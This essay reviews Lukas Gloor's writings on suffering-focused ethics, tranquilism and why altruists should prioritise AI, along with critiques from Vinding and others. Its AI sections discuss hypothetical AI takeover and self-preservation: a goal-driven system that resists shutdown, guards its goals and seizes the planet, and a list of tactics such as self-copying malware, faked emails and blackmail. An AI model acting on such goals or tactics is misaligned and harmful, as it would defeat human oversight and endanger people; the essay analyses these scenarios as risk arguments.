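# Lukas Gloor's essays on suffering-focused ethics and AI, 2016–2020

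## Background, and why Gloor told altruists to focus on AI

Lukas Gloor writes about ethics and the long-term future. In four essays published at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), he argued that reducing suffering deserves moral priority and that this is a reason to work on advanced AI. The essays are *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), *Tranquilism* (2017) and *Cause Prioritization for Downside-Focused Value Systems* (2018).

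FRI began in July 2013 as part of the Effective Altruism Foundation, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. In March 2020, FRI renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) attributed the change to its new focus on building a research community around s-risks.

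An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts, meaning significant relative to expected future suffering.

Gloor revised the essays after publishing them. He dates the AI essay to November 2016 (a bibliographic record has 7 December) and last updated it in August 2019. An earlier wording survives because Magnus Vinding copied out the body of the essay, paragraph by paragraph, in his 2018 critique *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*.

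### From human-level AI to the colonisation of space

The AI essay starts by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition Gloor takes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Intelligence in this sense includes rationality and self-control, so an overconfident person with a high IQ may not rank very high. Gloor chose this definition because the agents best at achieving their goals are most likely to shape the future. He also uses "AI" broadly, to cover any future in which some outgrowth of information technology, possibly spread over many interacting systems, has displaced biological human minds as the dominant force.

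To judge whether this could happen this century, Gloor relied on a survey in which Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers when they expected human-level AI. The median answers were 2024 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance, and the means were 2034 and 2072. Gloor allowed that such experts might lean towards short timelines, but he still put the chance that machines overtake human intelligence this century above 15% on very conservative assumptions.

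Gloor also argued that if researchers cannot design a human-level system, they might instead copy a particular human brain through whole brain emulation, which is software that reproduces the brain's pattern of computation. Emulated scientists could then work on the design problem at high speed and in hundreds of copies. So anyone who thinks superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than human experts in virtually all respects) will never arrive has to be confident that both routes will fail.

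Gloor also doesn't think that human intelligence is near a ceiling. Natural selection never optimised for intelligence as such. Brains use a lot of energy, and babies with larger heads would have caused more mothers to die in childbirth. He takes a list of machine advantages from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014): signals travel millions of times faster than in neurons, hardware can fill a warehouse, and anyone can copy or edit software. Rockets fly faster than falcons, and Gloor sees no strong reason why machines couldn't surpass biological intelligence in the same way.

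AI could advance quickly from human level to far above it. An AI slightly better than its designers at AI research could improve itself, and the improved version could do the same, in a process that might take less than a year. The mathematician I. J. Good described this intelligence explosion in 1965. Gloor calls the case for it speculative and considers a slower takeoff, over years or decades, also possible. He remarks that even twenty years would be short notice for governments.

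On Gloor's definition, extra intelligence makes a system better at pursuing its goal but doesn't change the goal, so it wouldn't make the system moral. In his deliberately silly example, a company that sells spam filters builds a superintelligence whose only aim is to minimise spam. The system considers arguing with the spammers, realises that some people are trolls, and concludes that the safest course is to seize the planet and kill everyone who might get a message past it. It may understand the moral objections, but nothing in its design responds to them. The example draws on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, for the image of a vast "mind space" in which all of humanity is a small blob, and on Stuart Armstrong for the thesis that intelligence and goals can vary independently.

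Gloor draws on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, and again on Bostrom, for the final steps of his argument. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gain more intelligence and resources, keep running, and preserve its current goal. A spam filter, for example, cannot stop spam if someone switches it off. Gloor adds that engineers tend to build maximisers, which keep trying to improve a result that is already good enough. A maximiser that is 99.99% sure of success would use a galaxy's computing power to reach 99.991%. He concludes that even a modest goal would probably lead to human extinction and the colonisation of space, unless the designers deliberately limit the system's impact.

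Little of this is original, and in his acknowledgements Gloor singles out Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the blogger Scott Alexander. He himself emphasises what the colonisers would build in space and whether any of it could suffer.

### Four routes to astronomical suffering

Gloor writes that if an AI with the wrong values takes over, the best anyone could hope for is that all its machinery is inanimate. Every human would be dead, but a universe of lifeless factories contains no suffering. He worries about machinery that includes minds. Ranking the lifeless universe above other plausible outcomes already relies on his moral premise that preventing suffering comes first.

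An AI spreading through space would need workers that can learn. Citing work by Mayank Daswani and Jan Leike on happiness in learning agents, Gloor suggests that sentience goes along with intelligence and learning. If so, the workers might suffer, and an AI without compassionate values would have no reason to care about their suffering.

Good intentions could also lead there. Some people want to fill space with happy minds. An AI with that aim, or a half-right version of it, might create astronomical numbers of minds but misjudge how they feel, or care only that they exist. Later writers call the half-right case a "near miss". An AI might also rerun evolution on many simulated planets to estimate how common aliens are and what they value, and each run could repeat millions of years of human and wild-animal suffering. Finally, expanding civilisations might meet and go to war along an immense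 frontier.

These routes depend on different conditions. Suffering workers and simulated ancestors could be by-products of almost any goal, including spam, as long as sentient labour or sentient simulations are useful for achieving it. A botched attempt to create happy minds requires designers who partly succeed, and war requires a second civilisation. Gloor doesn't assign a probability to any of these routes.

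Gloor expects sources of future suffering to follow a power law, with most of the expected total coming from a few rare scenarios where things go very wrong, much as a few enormous wars account for most war deaths. But whether a power law is that concentrated depends on its exponent. The worst 1% of events account for about two-thirds of the total if the density of events of size x falls off as x^−2.1, but only a tenth if it falls off as x^−3. Gloor gives no exponent, and nobody has a record of cosmic catastrophes from which to estimate one. He also concludes from the claim that one should weigh how bad a scenario would be as well as how likely it is, and this more modest rule holds without an exponent.

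Most of this depends on artificial sentience being possible, as Gloor recognises. He argues that the main positions in the philosophy of mind leave room for it. Functionalists, who define a mind by what a system does rather than what it is made of, accept that minds could run on digital hardware. So do eliminativists, who deny that consciousness is anything beyond such processes. Even David Chalmers and Galen Strawson, who think consciousness is irreducible, hold views that allow for sentient computers under some conditions. Gloor then asks the reader to imagine an emulated brain in a robot body with a finely made face, pleading exactly as the original person would that it is conscious, and to consider how sure anyone could be that this was a facade.

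The thought experiment is persuasive about emulations, because an emulation copies a brain's internal organisation as well as its behaviour. It is much less persuasive about the AI workers, which might reach the same competence by quite different means. It also does not show how often a sentient machine would feel bad.

Gloor quotes a figure from Bostrom of 10^29 simulated humans per second for the resources of our galactic supercluster. At that scale, even a modest probability of artificial suffering is enough for it to make up most of the expected suffering. Gloor concludes that unless one is "very confident indeed" that minds on computers cannot suffer, most of the future's expected suffering lies in futures where superintelligent AI colonises space.

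Gloor later softened this part of the essay. Compared with the text Vinding quotes, the 2019 version adds that colonisation would multiply activity "for good or for evil", that happy minds are also probable, and that AI workers could feel happiness as well as suffering.

### The ultimate lever

However large the stakes, altruists also need a practical way to influence the far future. Gloor admits that it is hard to predict, and there is plenty of suffering closer at hand in factory farms and poor countries. His solution is to look for levers, meaning institutions that last and keep reacting to events. The drafters of the US Constitution could not foresee the present, yet their document still constrains it. The founders of the League of Nations failed to prevent the next war but still influenced the United Nations. Such people did not need to predict centuries of history in detail, because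 they could shape a decision-maker that would still be there to respond to events.

A superintelligence would be the extreme case. It would have reason to guard its goals, so they would plausibly outlast any charter and perhaps persist for billions of years. Without such a system, the good that altruists do this decade would fade as societies change or collapse. An AI would also colonise space faster and more efficiently than humans could, turning more matter and energy into computation. Shaping AI would therefore combine the most stable influence with the highest stakes. Gloor also means this argument to persuade people who mainly want to realise the best futures, since the same resources could support a utopia.

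Gloor's argument has a gap, which he partly concedes. If researchers fail to solve the problem of loading values into an AI, human values may never shape its goals. Altruists also have to influence the system before it starts protecting its existing goals, and Gloor does not estimate how much one more person or dollar would achieve. His proposals are correspondingly modest. He recommends doing more research and raising awareness of suffering-focused ethics, anti-speciesism and the suffering of "weird" minds, especially among groups likely to control an AI's goals. He says that not everyone should work on technical alignment.

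Gloor expects critics to call the argument Pascalian, meaning that it lets a tiny chance of an enormous payoff override everything else. He answers that smarter-than-human AI and space colonisation both fit the known laws of nature, and that it would be surprising to learn that either is impossible. He also cites Leó Szilárd, who lobbied for precautions around nuclear bombs well before anyone had built one.

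This is only a partial answer. It addresses the suspicion that someone has made up the stakes, and an event with a 15% chance is not a long shot. But the relevant probability is that an altruist's work changes how much suffering an AI-run future contains, and that could be tiny even if the scenario is consistent with physics. Vinding gives the example of a Bugatti in the Stone Age, which would have broken no law of nature but was extremely unlikely.

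### What "intelligence" has to mean

Vinding also writes from a suffering-focused point of view, so his disagreement with Gloor is about facts and concepts. He says Gloor defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but then relies on evidence about cognitive ability, which is much narrower. Vinding argues that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would drive no faster. Most machines already run at 15 to 40 percent of their maximum physical efficiency, so their efficiency could double only once or twice. Human power comes from hands, language, power stations and many other people. A system with greater cognitive ability than any human might therefore still fail to achieve its goals in a world that humans built for themselves.

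Gloor had faced a version of this objection by July 2017, in a published exchange with Tobias Baumann, who also writes on how to reduce suffering. Baumann was responding to the remark that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. He replied in *Tool use and intelligence* that the advantage lies in tools, the product of thousands of years of cultural evolution. Gloor answered that tools multiply the returns to intelligence. He argued that a superintelligence in the Stone Age would probably run out of electricity and achieve nothing, but that it would have a far better chance today and a better one still in a more computerised century.

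Baumann conceded a decent probability that a smarter-than-human AI could achieve dominance, for instance by coercing people into doing what it could not do itself. But he doubted that AI would arrive in that form. He expected machines to overtake humans in one domain after another, with common sense and social skill among the difficult ones.

Vinding (2017) was less accommodating in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, pointing out that a more advanced society also contains more capable rivals to an AI, has more technology for it to master, and knows more about the risks.

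Gloor acknowledged the distinction in a footnote to the AI essay, which gives two scales of intelligence. A chimpanzee scores 200, an average human 245 and Einstein 253 on the scale that stresses innate ability. The scores are 350, 500 and 750 on the scale that counts a lifetime of learning and tool use. Neither scale explains how an intelligent system would gain control of the planet, so Gloor lists possible tactics: self-copying malware, online poker winnings, faked emails, blackmail and a virus that unwitting lab assistants assemble. Vinding asks why one system should be so much better at all this than everyone else, including the people running specialised software to stop it, and the only real answer in the essay is a fast takeoff.

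Vinding also argues from chess that the best humans may already be close to the limit in many skills. A beginner has a rating of about 800, the record for a human is 2882, and estimates for perfect play come to around 3600. He considers the last gap small, but under the standard rating formula, a player 718 points behind can expect to score fewer than two points in a hundred games. Gloor had anticipated the general idea in the exchange with Baumann. He noted that top poker players were losing their edge as the game came nearer to being solved, but that poker is a narrow game with no easy discoveries left, unlike gaining influence in the real world.

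### Takeoff, then and now

Vinding argues against a fast takeoff in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* and a companion essay, on the grounds that people already use their best machines to design better ones, and growth has stayed gradual. He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam: Intel uses its chips to help design faster chips, and this has not led to runaway growth. Even if a million times as many agents worked on better software, other bottlenecks would soon emerge, such as hardware production and energy. In 2018 Vinding put the chance of an AI overpowering civilisation at no more than about one in a thousand.

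Gloor kept every step of the argument in his 2019 revision, made after the critique. That same year, someone on the forum LessWrong asked for rebuttals to the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the research group AI Impacts, who had argued against a sudden jump. Gloor (2019), in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, replied that he was not an explicit proponent of a hard takeoff, but that their arguments had not fully convinced him.

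The survey's median year for a 10% chance of a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical human was 2024. That year has passed, which neither confirms nor refutes a 10% forecast. Vinding fairly objected that this target moves, because people displaced by machines take up work that machines cannot do. But in 2018 he listed meaningful conversation and fast learning from a few examples among the things computers could not do, and AI models now do both. Gloor's refusal to rule out timelines of "a decade or two" looks more reasonable now than it did then.

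AI systems have also begun to do part of the research that produces their successors. This weakens the argument from Intel. Intel's chips helped its engineers without replacing them, so steady growth under that arrangement is a poor guide to what happens once software does the engineers' work. Mines, factories and power plants still limit how fast progress can go, and faster research does not imply that a single system will get far ahead of all the others.

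### Is a single AI the right target?

Even a fast takeoff would not establish Gloor's conclusion, because Vinding describes another scenario with similar stakes, in which humans with fast ships and excellent software colonise space themselves. They too could create suffering workers, run cruel simulations and fight wars, and a growth race between the United States and China might continue beyond Earth. Vinding thinks this is much more likely than colonisation by a rogue AI. Gloor says in a footnote that an AI would expand more quickly and efficiently. Vinding replies that both kinds of coloniser would end up using the best available methods soon enough, at least on cosmic timescales.

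Gloor could say that such futures count as AI futures under his broad definition, and some of them would. But then the advice to focus on AI comes close to advice to focus on the long-term future, and the lever argument no longer holds. That argument requires a dominant system, or a tightly unified group of systems, with a goal that someone can influence in advance and that then stays fixed. Vinding accuses Gloor of moving between the broad claim and the narrow one, and on this point the accusation is fair.

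Vinding closes by treating Gloor's case as a chain of eight conditional steps and multiplying their probabilities. Credences like Gloor's, all above 0.9, give about 0.77, while Vinding's own give about 0.00000004. Setting every step at 0.5 gives 0.004, and at 0.75 gives 0.1.

These sums prove less than they seem to. Vinding does not say which eight steps he means, and he describes the figures as more or less random. Some of Gloor's steps are alternatives that need not all happen, since human-level AI might come by design or by emulation, and takeoff might be fast or slow. More importantly, a probability of 0.1, or even 0.004, would be more than enough if the stakes were as lopsided as Gloor believes. The calculation weakens his case only if human-led colonisation makes the stakes less lopsided.

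In his later essays, Vinding turns to laws, institutions and shared values, which could influence many systems at once and matter in slow transitions as well as fast ones. If power ends up spread over many systems, an altruist who bets on one may well pick the wrong one. In practice, Vinding is closer to Gloor than the argument suggests. In 2018 he endorsed nearly all of Gloor's proposals, and he thought that spreading concern for suffering looked even more valuable once humans were among the possible colonisers.

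## Why suffering should come first: four intuitions and tranquilism

Gloor's argument about the far future assumes that preventing suffering matters more than adding happiness, a view he defends in two essays. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) has no byline and uses "we" throughout, but Ajantaival (2023), in *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, credits it to Gloor alone. The other essay, *Tranquilism*, proposes a theory of what makes an experience good or bad.

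Suffering-focused ethics is an umbrella term for moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Most of these views also value other things. The 2016 essay offers four intuitions, meaning considered starting points for a moral theory, and argues that any one of them can justify making suffering a priority. It does not build a complete theory. A reader could accept only one of the intuitions and still value love or achievement.

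### Making people happy, or making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Gloor illustrates this with a traveller and two planets. On one, the traveller could give 1,000 miserable beings the means to live happily. The other is empty, and the traveller could fill it with 1,000,000 happy beings. Many people would help the miserable beings first, and would choose their planet if there were time for only one.

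People react differently when the new beings would be miserable. Most would rather let 1,000 happy beings become miserable than create 1,000,000 miserable ones to prevent it. So they seem to care about suffering whether or not the sufferers exist yet, but about happiness mainly for those who already exist.

Philosophers call this pattern the procreation asymmetry. There is a strong reason not to create a child who would be miserable, but no reason to create one who would be happy. The philosopher Christoph Fehige reaches a similar result by considering preferences. On his view, antifrustrationism, a frustrated preference is bad, but creating a preference and then satisfying it achieves nothing. Otherwise one could do enormous good by creating beings who want only what is going to happen anyway. Peter Singer once compared creating a preference in order to satisfy it to running up a debt in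 order to pay it off.

One argument for the asymmetry is that only people who exist can complain. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. If nobody presses it, there is no Eve to object, whereas someone whose life is miserable exists and can object.

Gloor's essay lists the philosopher Jeff McMahan as a defender of symmetry, which overstates his position. In *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan (2009) finds the asymmetry compelling but very hard to justify. If the good things in a possible life counted for nothing, the bad things would always be a reason against having the child, however happy the child would be. Defenders of the asymmetry therefore have to say that the good things can cancel out the bad ones but never give a reason to create the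 life, which McMahan calls ad hoc. He also thinks that when someone decides against having a miserable child, nobody exists who is better off as a result. The reason for the decision must then be impersonal, and happiness might supply impersonal reasons too.

McMahan (2012) argues in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* that creating a happy person benefits her, even though she would not otherwise have been worse off.

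Neutrality also leads to paradoxes, as Gloor acknowledges in a footnote citing the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child whose life is worth 50, or the same child with a life worth 90. If adding a happy child is exactly as good as not adding one, then both lives are as good as no child and therefore as good as each other, even though a life worth 90 is clearly better than one worth 50.

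McMahan accepts a weaker asymmetry, on which we have some reason to create happy lives but a stronger reason not to create miserable ones. This would not be enough for Gloor when populations are very large. If preventing a miserable life matters ten times as much as creating an equally happy one, eleven happy lives outweigh one miserable life. The two-planets example is meant to show that even a weighting of a thousand to one isn't enough, but people may fail to picture how much larger a million is than a thousand.

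### A week of torture for forty years of bliss

Gloor's next intuition is that no amount of happiness can make up for torture-level suffering. He offers a choice between dying painlessly now and enduring the worst possible torture for a week, followed by forty years of bliss in an experience machine, a simulation that feels completely real. Entering the machine means abandoning loved ones and real-world goals, so they can't be a reason to accept the torture. People who choose death seem to think that, at least in their own case, happiness cannot outweigh torture.

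Some people would accept this bargain, however. Gloor replies that a person might reasonably accept it for herself, but that this wouldn't make it right to impose it on others. During the torture she would want to cancel the bargain, and years into the bliss she might be glad she made it, so there is no neutral moment from which to judge it.

He adds a case he calls the consciousness board. When someone walks barefoot over burning sand to go for a swim, the swim seems worth the pain. He compares this with a supercomputer that can produce moments of experience. Its operator could devote 10% of its capacity to painful hot-sand moments and 90% to happy swimming moments, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. It is much less clear that the swimming justifies the pain in this case, because whoever feels the hot sand never gets to swim.

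This is a good reason to be careful about trade-offs between people. But hot sand causes mild pain rather than anything like torture, so if the example works, it counts against compensating even mild pain. That is a much broader claim than the one Gloor set out to support.

The narrower claim requires a threshold, and Gloor admits that thresholds are problematic. Suppose happiness can compensate for pain of intensity 89, but nothing can compensate for pain of intensity 90. Then enough happiness could compensate for a million years of pain at 89, but no amount could compensate for a minute at 90.

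### The monks and the button

Many people, especially in Buddhist traditions, think of happiness as the absence of suffering. In Gloor's example, 1,000 monks sit in a temple, perfectly content. The temple will collapse in ten minutes and kill them all, and nobody can prevent it. Pressing a button would release a gas that gives them extreme euphoria with no side effects. Gloor expects most people to find pressing the button nice but unimportant. Nobody would call it unimportant if the mild suffering of 1,000 people were turned into agony.

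The order of events may influence this reaction. If the monks were already euphoric, returning them to quiet meditation might look like a loss. Gloor concedes this in a footnote, but replies that they would still be perfectly fine afterwards. They would, but they could still have been better off before. If people see a loss in ending the euphoria but hardly any gain in starting it, their indifference to the button is weak evidence that contentment and euphoria are equally good.

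### When more happiness stops mattering

The fourth intuition is that happiness is good in itself but has diminishing returns. Gloor imagines ten billion maximally happy people who never suffer. Their number could be multiplied by a billion, but then every life, old and new, would contain a lot of mild suffering, some moderate suffering and a few moments of strong suffering, while still being worth living. This is a version of Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, and most people would probably prefer the smaller civilisation.

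Many of them would still welcome doubling the smaller civilisation if every life stayed perfect. Gloor infers that they value extra happy lives, but less and less as the total grows. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has compared this to a beautiful painting with dirt on it. He would very much like someone to clean off the dirt, but the value of making the painting bigger might level off. Another miserable life, by contrast, seems just as bad however many there already are.

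Someone who doesn't believe in diminishing returns might still reject the expansion because it makes the original ten billion people worse off.

Gloor recognises that the intuition is also hard to turn into a formula. Suppose the happiness of n people is worth 1,000n/(n + 1,000), which can never exceed 1,000, while each person also has mild suffering worth −0.01, which adds up without limit. These are very good lives, since the first person's happiness adds almost 1 and their suffering subtracts only 0.01.

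| People | Value of happiness | Mild suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | −10 | 490 |
| 9,000 | 900 | −90 | 810 |
| 10,000 | 909 | −100 | 809 |
| 100,000 | 990 | −1,000 | −10 |

After the 9,000th person, each additional, almost perfectly happy life makes the world worse. A world of 100,000 such people is worse than an empty one.

To avoid this result, Gloor suggests that minor suffering within a happy life should never add up to something negative overall, while extreme suffering, or the suffering of a being whose whole life is a few painful moments, should always count in full. This works, but it requires one rule for adding up pain within a life and another for adding it up across lives. Gloor accepts that such rules tend to look arbitrary, and says that moral intuitions may be too complex for a few simple principles to capture.

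Diminishing returns also justify prioritizing suffering only when there is already a great deal of happiness. In the example, the first few hundred happy people still add a lot of value.

### Tranquilism

The monks suggested that contentment might be as good as bliss. Gloor (2017) develops this idea into a theory in *Tranquilism*, which he describes as a draft for a philosophy journal. He contrasts tranquilism with hedonism, which he defines as the view that experiences range from bad through neutral to good according to how unpleasant or pleasant they are. Tranquilism has no positive half of the scale. A moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if it contains no craving for change, and the stronger the craving, the worse the moment. The intensity of pleasure does not itself affect the moment's value.

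A craving is a consciously felt need to change something about one's current experience. It may begin with the thought of something better, as when a smoker longs for a cigarette, or with something bothersome, such as an uncomfortable shoe. Pleasure is useful because it drives cravings away, but meditating or becoming absorbed in a video game can do the same.

Cravings differ from preferences, which people have even when they are unconscious, and from reflection-based desires, such as wanting a university degree because it serves one's goals. Suppose someone at work longs to be at the beach until an enjoyable conversation with a colleague makes her forget about it. She still isn't at the beach, but nothing bothers her anymore. Gloor concludes that the felt need was the problem, so losing it through distraction is as good as satisfying it.

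He finds support in pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report feeling pain but not minding it. If there is no reason to prevent pain that bothers nobody, then ordinary pain is bad because of the craving for it to stop. This is a good argument against the view that the bare sensation is bad. A hedonist, however, can say that these patients' pain lacks the unpleasantness that makes other pain bad. And since the condition involves only pain, it can't show that pleasure has no value of its own.

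To examine pleasure, Gloor asks the reader to imagine lying half-asleep in a comfortable bed at three in the morning. If you walk for a minute in the cold, you can have two hours of the most intense pleasure of your life, after which you will go back to sleep and forget everything. Someone might go because enjoying a lot of pleasure is one of their goals, or because imagining it makes them crave it. If neither is true, Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine to stay in bed.

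But a comfortable, sleepy person might also fail to get up to prevent two hours of pain later that night, especially if she knew she would forget it. Her lack of craving now doesn't show that the pain would be harmless. Gloor could answer that she will crave relief when the pain comes, whereas she will never miss the pleasure. That difference is real, but it counts against the pleasure only if its absence can't be bad unless she misses it.

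### From contentment to non-existence

Gloor's view has ancient roots. Buddhists trace suffering to craving, and Epicurus thought that people need pleasure only when its absence pains them. Because Epicurus also called freedom from pain and fear the greatest pleasure, many readers class him as a hedonist, though Gloor says this label is arguably wrong.

Epicurus also argued that death is nothing to us, because we and death are never present at the same time. Critics reply that death can be bad by depriving someone of good experiences. This reply is strong if pleasure is good in itself, since a shorter happy life contains less of it. According to tranquilism, pleasure is not good in itself, so death does not deprive anyone of such a good.

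Gloor therefore considers unconsciousness and never having existed to be as good as the best experiences. His definition of tranquilism doesn't require this, because it covers only moments of experience, but he presents it as a natural extension. Hedonists need a similar extra assumption to give dreamless sleep the same value as a neutral experience.

Others dispute whether death and never being born are comparable. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), Vinding recalls once reasoning that death is bad because it means less sentient life, and that failing to create people must be bad for the same reason. He now regards this as a kind of trick. The blog essay *It's Good To Create Happy People* defends the comparison, arguing that if creating someone cannot benefit her because she would otherwise not have existed, then saving her life cannot benefit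 her either, since she would otherwise not have existed during the years she gains. Tranquilism by itself has no good answer to this, but Gloor can say that a living person has plans that death would ruin.

### Pizza, potatoes and a piece of chocolate

Gloor accepts that most people enjoy pizza more than potatoes, but says that someone absorbed in eating potatoes may want nothing about the moment to be different. The comparison with pizza comes from outside the experience. He points out that philosophers used similar reasoning against John Stuart Mill, who thought it better to be a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied fool, even though the fool doesn't notice that anything is missing.

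The parallel is weaker than it looks, because Socrates' wisdom may make no difference to how the fool feels, while the extra pleasure of pizza is part of how eating it feels. Gloor compares the intensity of pleasure to the amount of endorphins released, but hedonists would immediately reject that comparison because nobody feels the amount of endorphins directly.

Knutsson (2022) defends a related view, that no experience feels better than a completely undisturbed one. If he is right, pizza adds no felt quality for a hedonist to value once a person is free of every disturbance. He discusses an example from the philosopher Tim O'Keefe, in which someone who is warm, full and hydrated still enjoys a piece of chocolate. Knutsson replies that this person may not have been undisturbed beforehand, because she could have been slightly bored or tense without noticing.

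That is possible, but it makes perfect experiences extremely rare, and Knutsson cannot remember ever having had one. Gloor, however, relies on familiar states such as falling asleep contentedly or being absorbed in music. If these contain hidden disturbances, they are poor examples of perfection. If they don't, the chocolate is still a problem for Knutsson. Gloor can accept that the chocolate adds pleasure, but then he has to deny that the added pleasure makes the moment better.

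Peak experiences make tranquilism harder to accept, because holding one's newborn child or winning a world championship seems far better than sitting contentedly in a chair. Gloor replies that much of the appeal of these moments comes from what they mean in a person's life, and that they would lose a lot of that appeal if they rested on false memories. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the remaining pleasure is worth anything.

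Depression raises a different difficulty, because a deeply apathetic person may be miserable without trying to change anything. Gloor says that such a person lacks drive or hope but still urgently wants to feel different, since otherwise nobody would call their state bad. He infers the craving from the badness, so the example isn't independent evidence that cravings are what make experiences bad.

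Gloor is more convincing about anticipation. Someone happily planning a holiday is thinking about something she doesn't yet have, but she feels no need to escape her present mood. He also concedes that people who often feel this kind of excitement, or who rarely have strong cravings, may find tranquilism less appealing.

### Does the inside view assume the answer?

Ajantaival says tranquilism takes an "inside view" of experience, on which a state is optimal if the person in it doesn't feel that it lacks anything. He contrasts this with the hedonist's "outside view" that more pleasure would be better even for someone who doesn't want it.

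But hedonists also judge experiences by how they feel from inside, and disagree with tranquilists about which features matter. Joy and calm may feel different even when both are free of complaint, and a person can have no complaint without judging that nothing could be better. Treating the absence of complaint as perfection already means rejecting hedonism. Gloor comes close to admitting this when he says that some hedonists might accept most of his description of the mind and still value happiness more than unconsciousness.

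But hedonism also needs a starting assumption. It implies that a perfectly contented person is missing something important, even though she feels no lack. Gloor asks what could make her leave this state, and suggests it would be either a new craving or a goal she happens to have.

One might answer that happiness includes a wish for it to continue, just as suffering includes a wish for it to end. Gloor's counterexample is the contentment that sleeping pills can bring, since people seldom fight sleep to prolong it. *notes on equanimity from the inside*, a first-person account of a ten-day meditation retreat, also lends him some support. The meditator preferred equanimity to bliss, and felt neither an urge to spread it nor a loss when it ended. But even images of friends dying horribly caused the meditator no distress, so some readers will doubt that a mind in that state is as well off as it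 could be. A commenter on the account cites experiments in which reducing people's desire for a drug did not reduce their euphoria. These suggest that pleasure can be separated from wanting more of it, as Gloor thinks, but a hedonist could still value the pleasure.

Tranquilism has drawn little detailed criticism from academic philosophers. Gloor notes that Thomas Hurka dismisses views of this kind in a single sentence. The fullest defence comes from the literature on what Ajantaival calls minimalist views, which define well-being as the absence of bad things and recognise no independent goods. He includes antifrustrationism, as well as views that count unmet interests or objective conditions such as ignorance as the bad things.

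Ajantaival argues that the alternatives also have an unpleasant implication. If enough pleasure can always offset suffering, a life containing unbearable agony and a great deal of pleasure can be better than a completely untroubled one. This is a serious problem for ordinary hedonism, but it doesn't show that pleasure is worthless, because someone can avoid the problem by holding that pleasure is good yet can never make up for agony.

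### The empty world

Taken alone, tranquilism ranks an empty world above one with billions of happy people and a single headache, because only the headache counts. Many philosophers think this is reason enough to reject such a view.

Gloor replies that tranquilism covers only the value of experiences and is not meant to be a complete moral theory. People also have goals, and achieving them may matter in itself. Killing happy people to prevent their minor discomforts would destroy almost everything they care about. Respect for their goals can therefore override what tranquilism implies about their experiences, as can reasons to cooperate with people whose values differ. Gloor thinks tranquilism is most useful for questions about beings who don't yet exist, since they have no goals to respect. It implies that creating new happy beings is never valuable in itself.

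Defenders also point out that classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, could require killing everyone to replace them with happier beings. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, even Johan Gustafsson, a critic of views that count only suffering, agrees that many common objections to those views have counterparts against classical utilitarianism. Ajantaival adds that if only experiences matter, ending a world is no different from never creating it, and he sees nothing terrible in leaving a world uncreated.

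The appeal to goals works less well for beings who have no long-term goals. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, McMahan (2024) raises this problem for the philosopher Christopher Belshaw, who holds that future pleasures cannot offset suffering unless someone desires them. Infants and many animals cannot want to go on living, so on Belshaw's view there is a reason to kill them painlessly, even if they would have had happy lives. Belshaw replies that other people's interests usually override this reason. McMahan objects that Belshaw never explains how those interests could justify letting an infant suffer without compensation.

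Tranquilism faces the same difficulty, because almost any infant will experience some cravings and a painless death would prevent them all. Gloor can add a separate rule against killing, or count the goals the infant would later form. But if an infant's future goals count, he needs to explain why the future goals of a child nobody has conceived yet don't count too.

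## What follows for priorities: s-risks, extinction and AI alignment

Tranquilism gives no value to creating new happy beings, and weaker suffering-focused views give it less weight than preventing suffering. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (EA Forum, 31 January 2018, last updated July 2021), Gloor recommends that people with such views try to improve the long-term future by preventing s-risks, especially through influencing how people build AI. He expects little from most efforts to prevent human extinction.

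### A label that combines values and facts

A value system is downside-focused if, given the facts about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends making very good futures more likely. Both definitions depend on forecasts as well as values. Gloor counts classical utilitarianism as upside-focused because he thinks the future offers more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. If the future looked bleak and nobody could do much to create happiness, classical utilitarianism would be downside-focused.

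People who see little value in adding happy beings to the world are downside-focused on almost any forecast. Gloor suggests, as a rough threshold, that those who do value it are downside-focused if they count extreme suffering as 100, or maybe 1,000, times as important as optimised happiness. He later explained that 100 was his own guess and that he had added 1,000 to be conservative.

In one of his examples, 99% of a vast future population are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. If each happy life counts as +1 and each miserable life as −1, every hundred lives add up to 98. With a weight of 100 on each miserable life, the total is −1, and with a weight of 1,000 it is −901. This mostly happy future therefore stops looking worth creating at a weight of about 100.

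The threshold is less precise than it sounds, because happiness and suffering have no natural units and presumably nobody has experienced either extreme. Many people find suffering the stronger of the two, but Gloor notes that evolution might explain this. An animal that could give itself unlimited pleasure would neglect everything else, while few animals would torture themselves if they could. Natural selection may therefore have limited pleasure more tightly than pain, and future technology could remove that limit. Others think that creating happiness, however intense, would still be less urgent than preventing agony.

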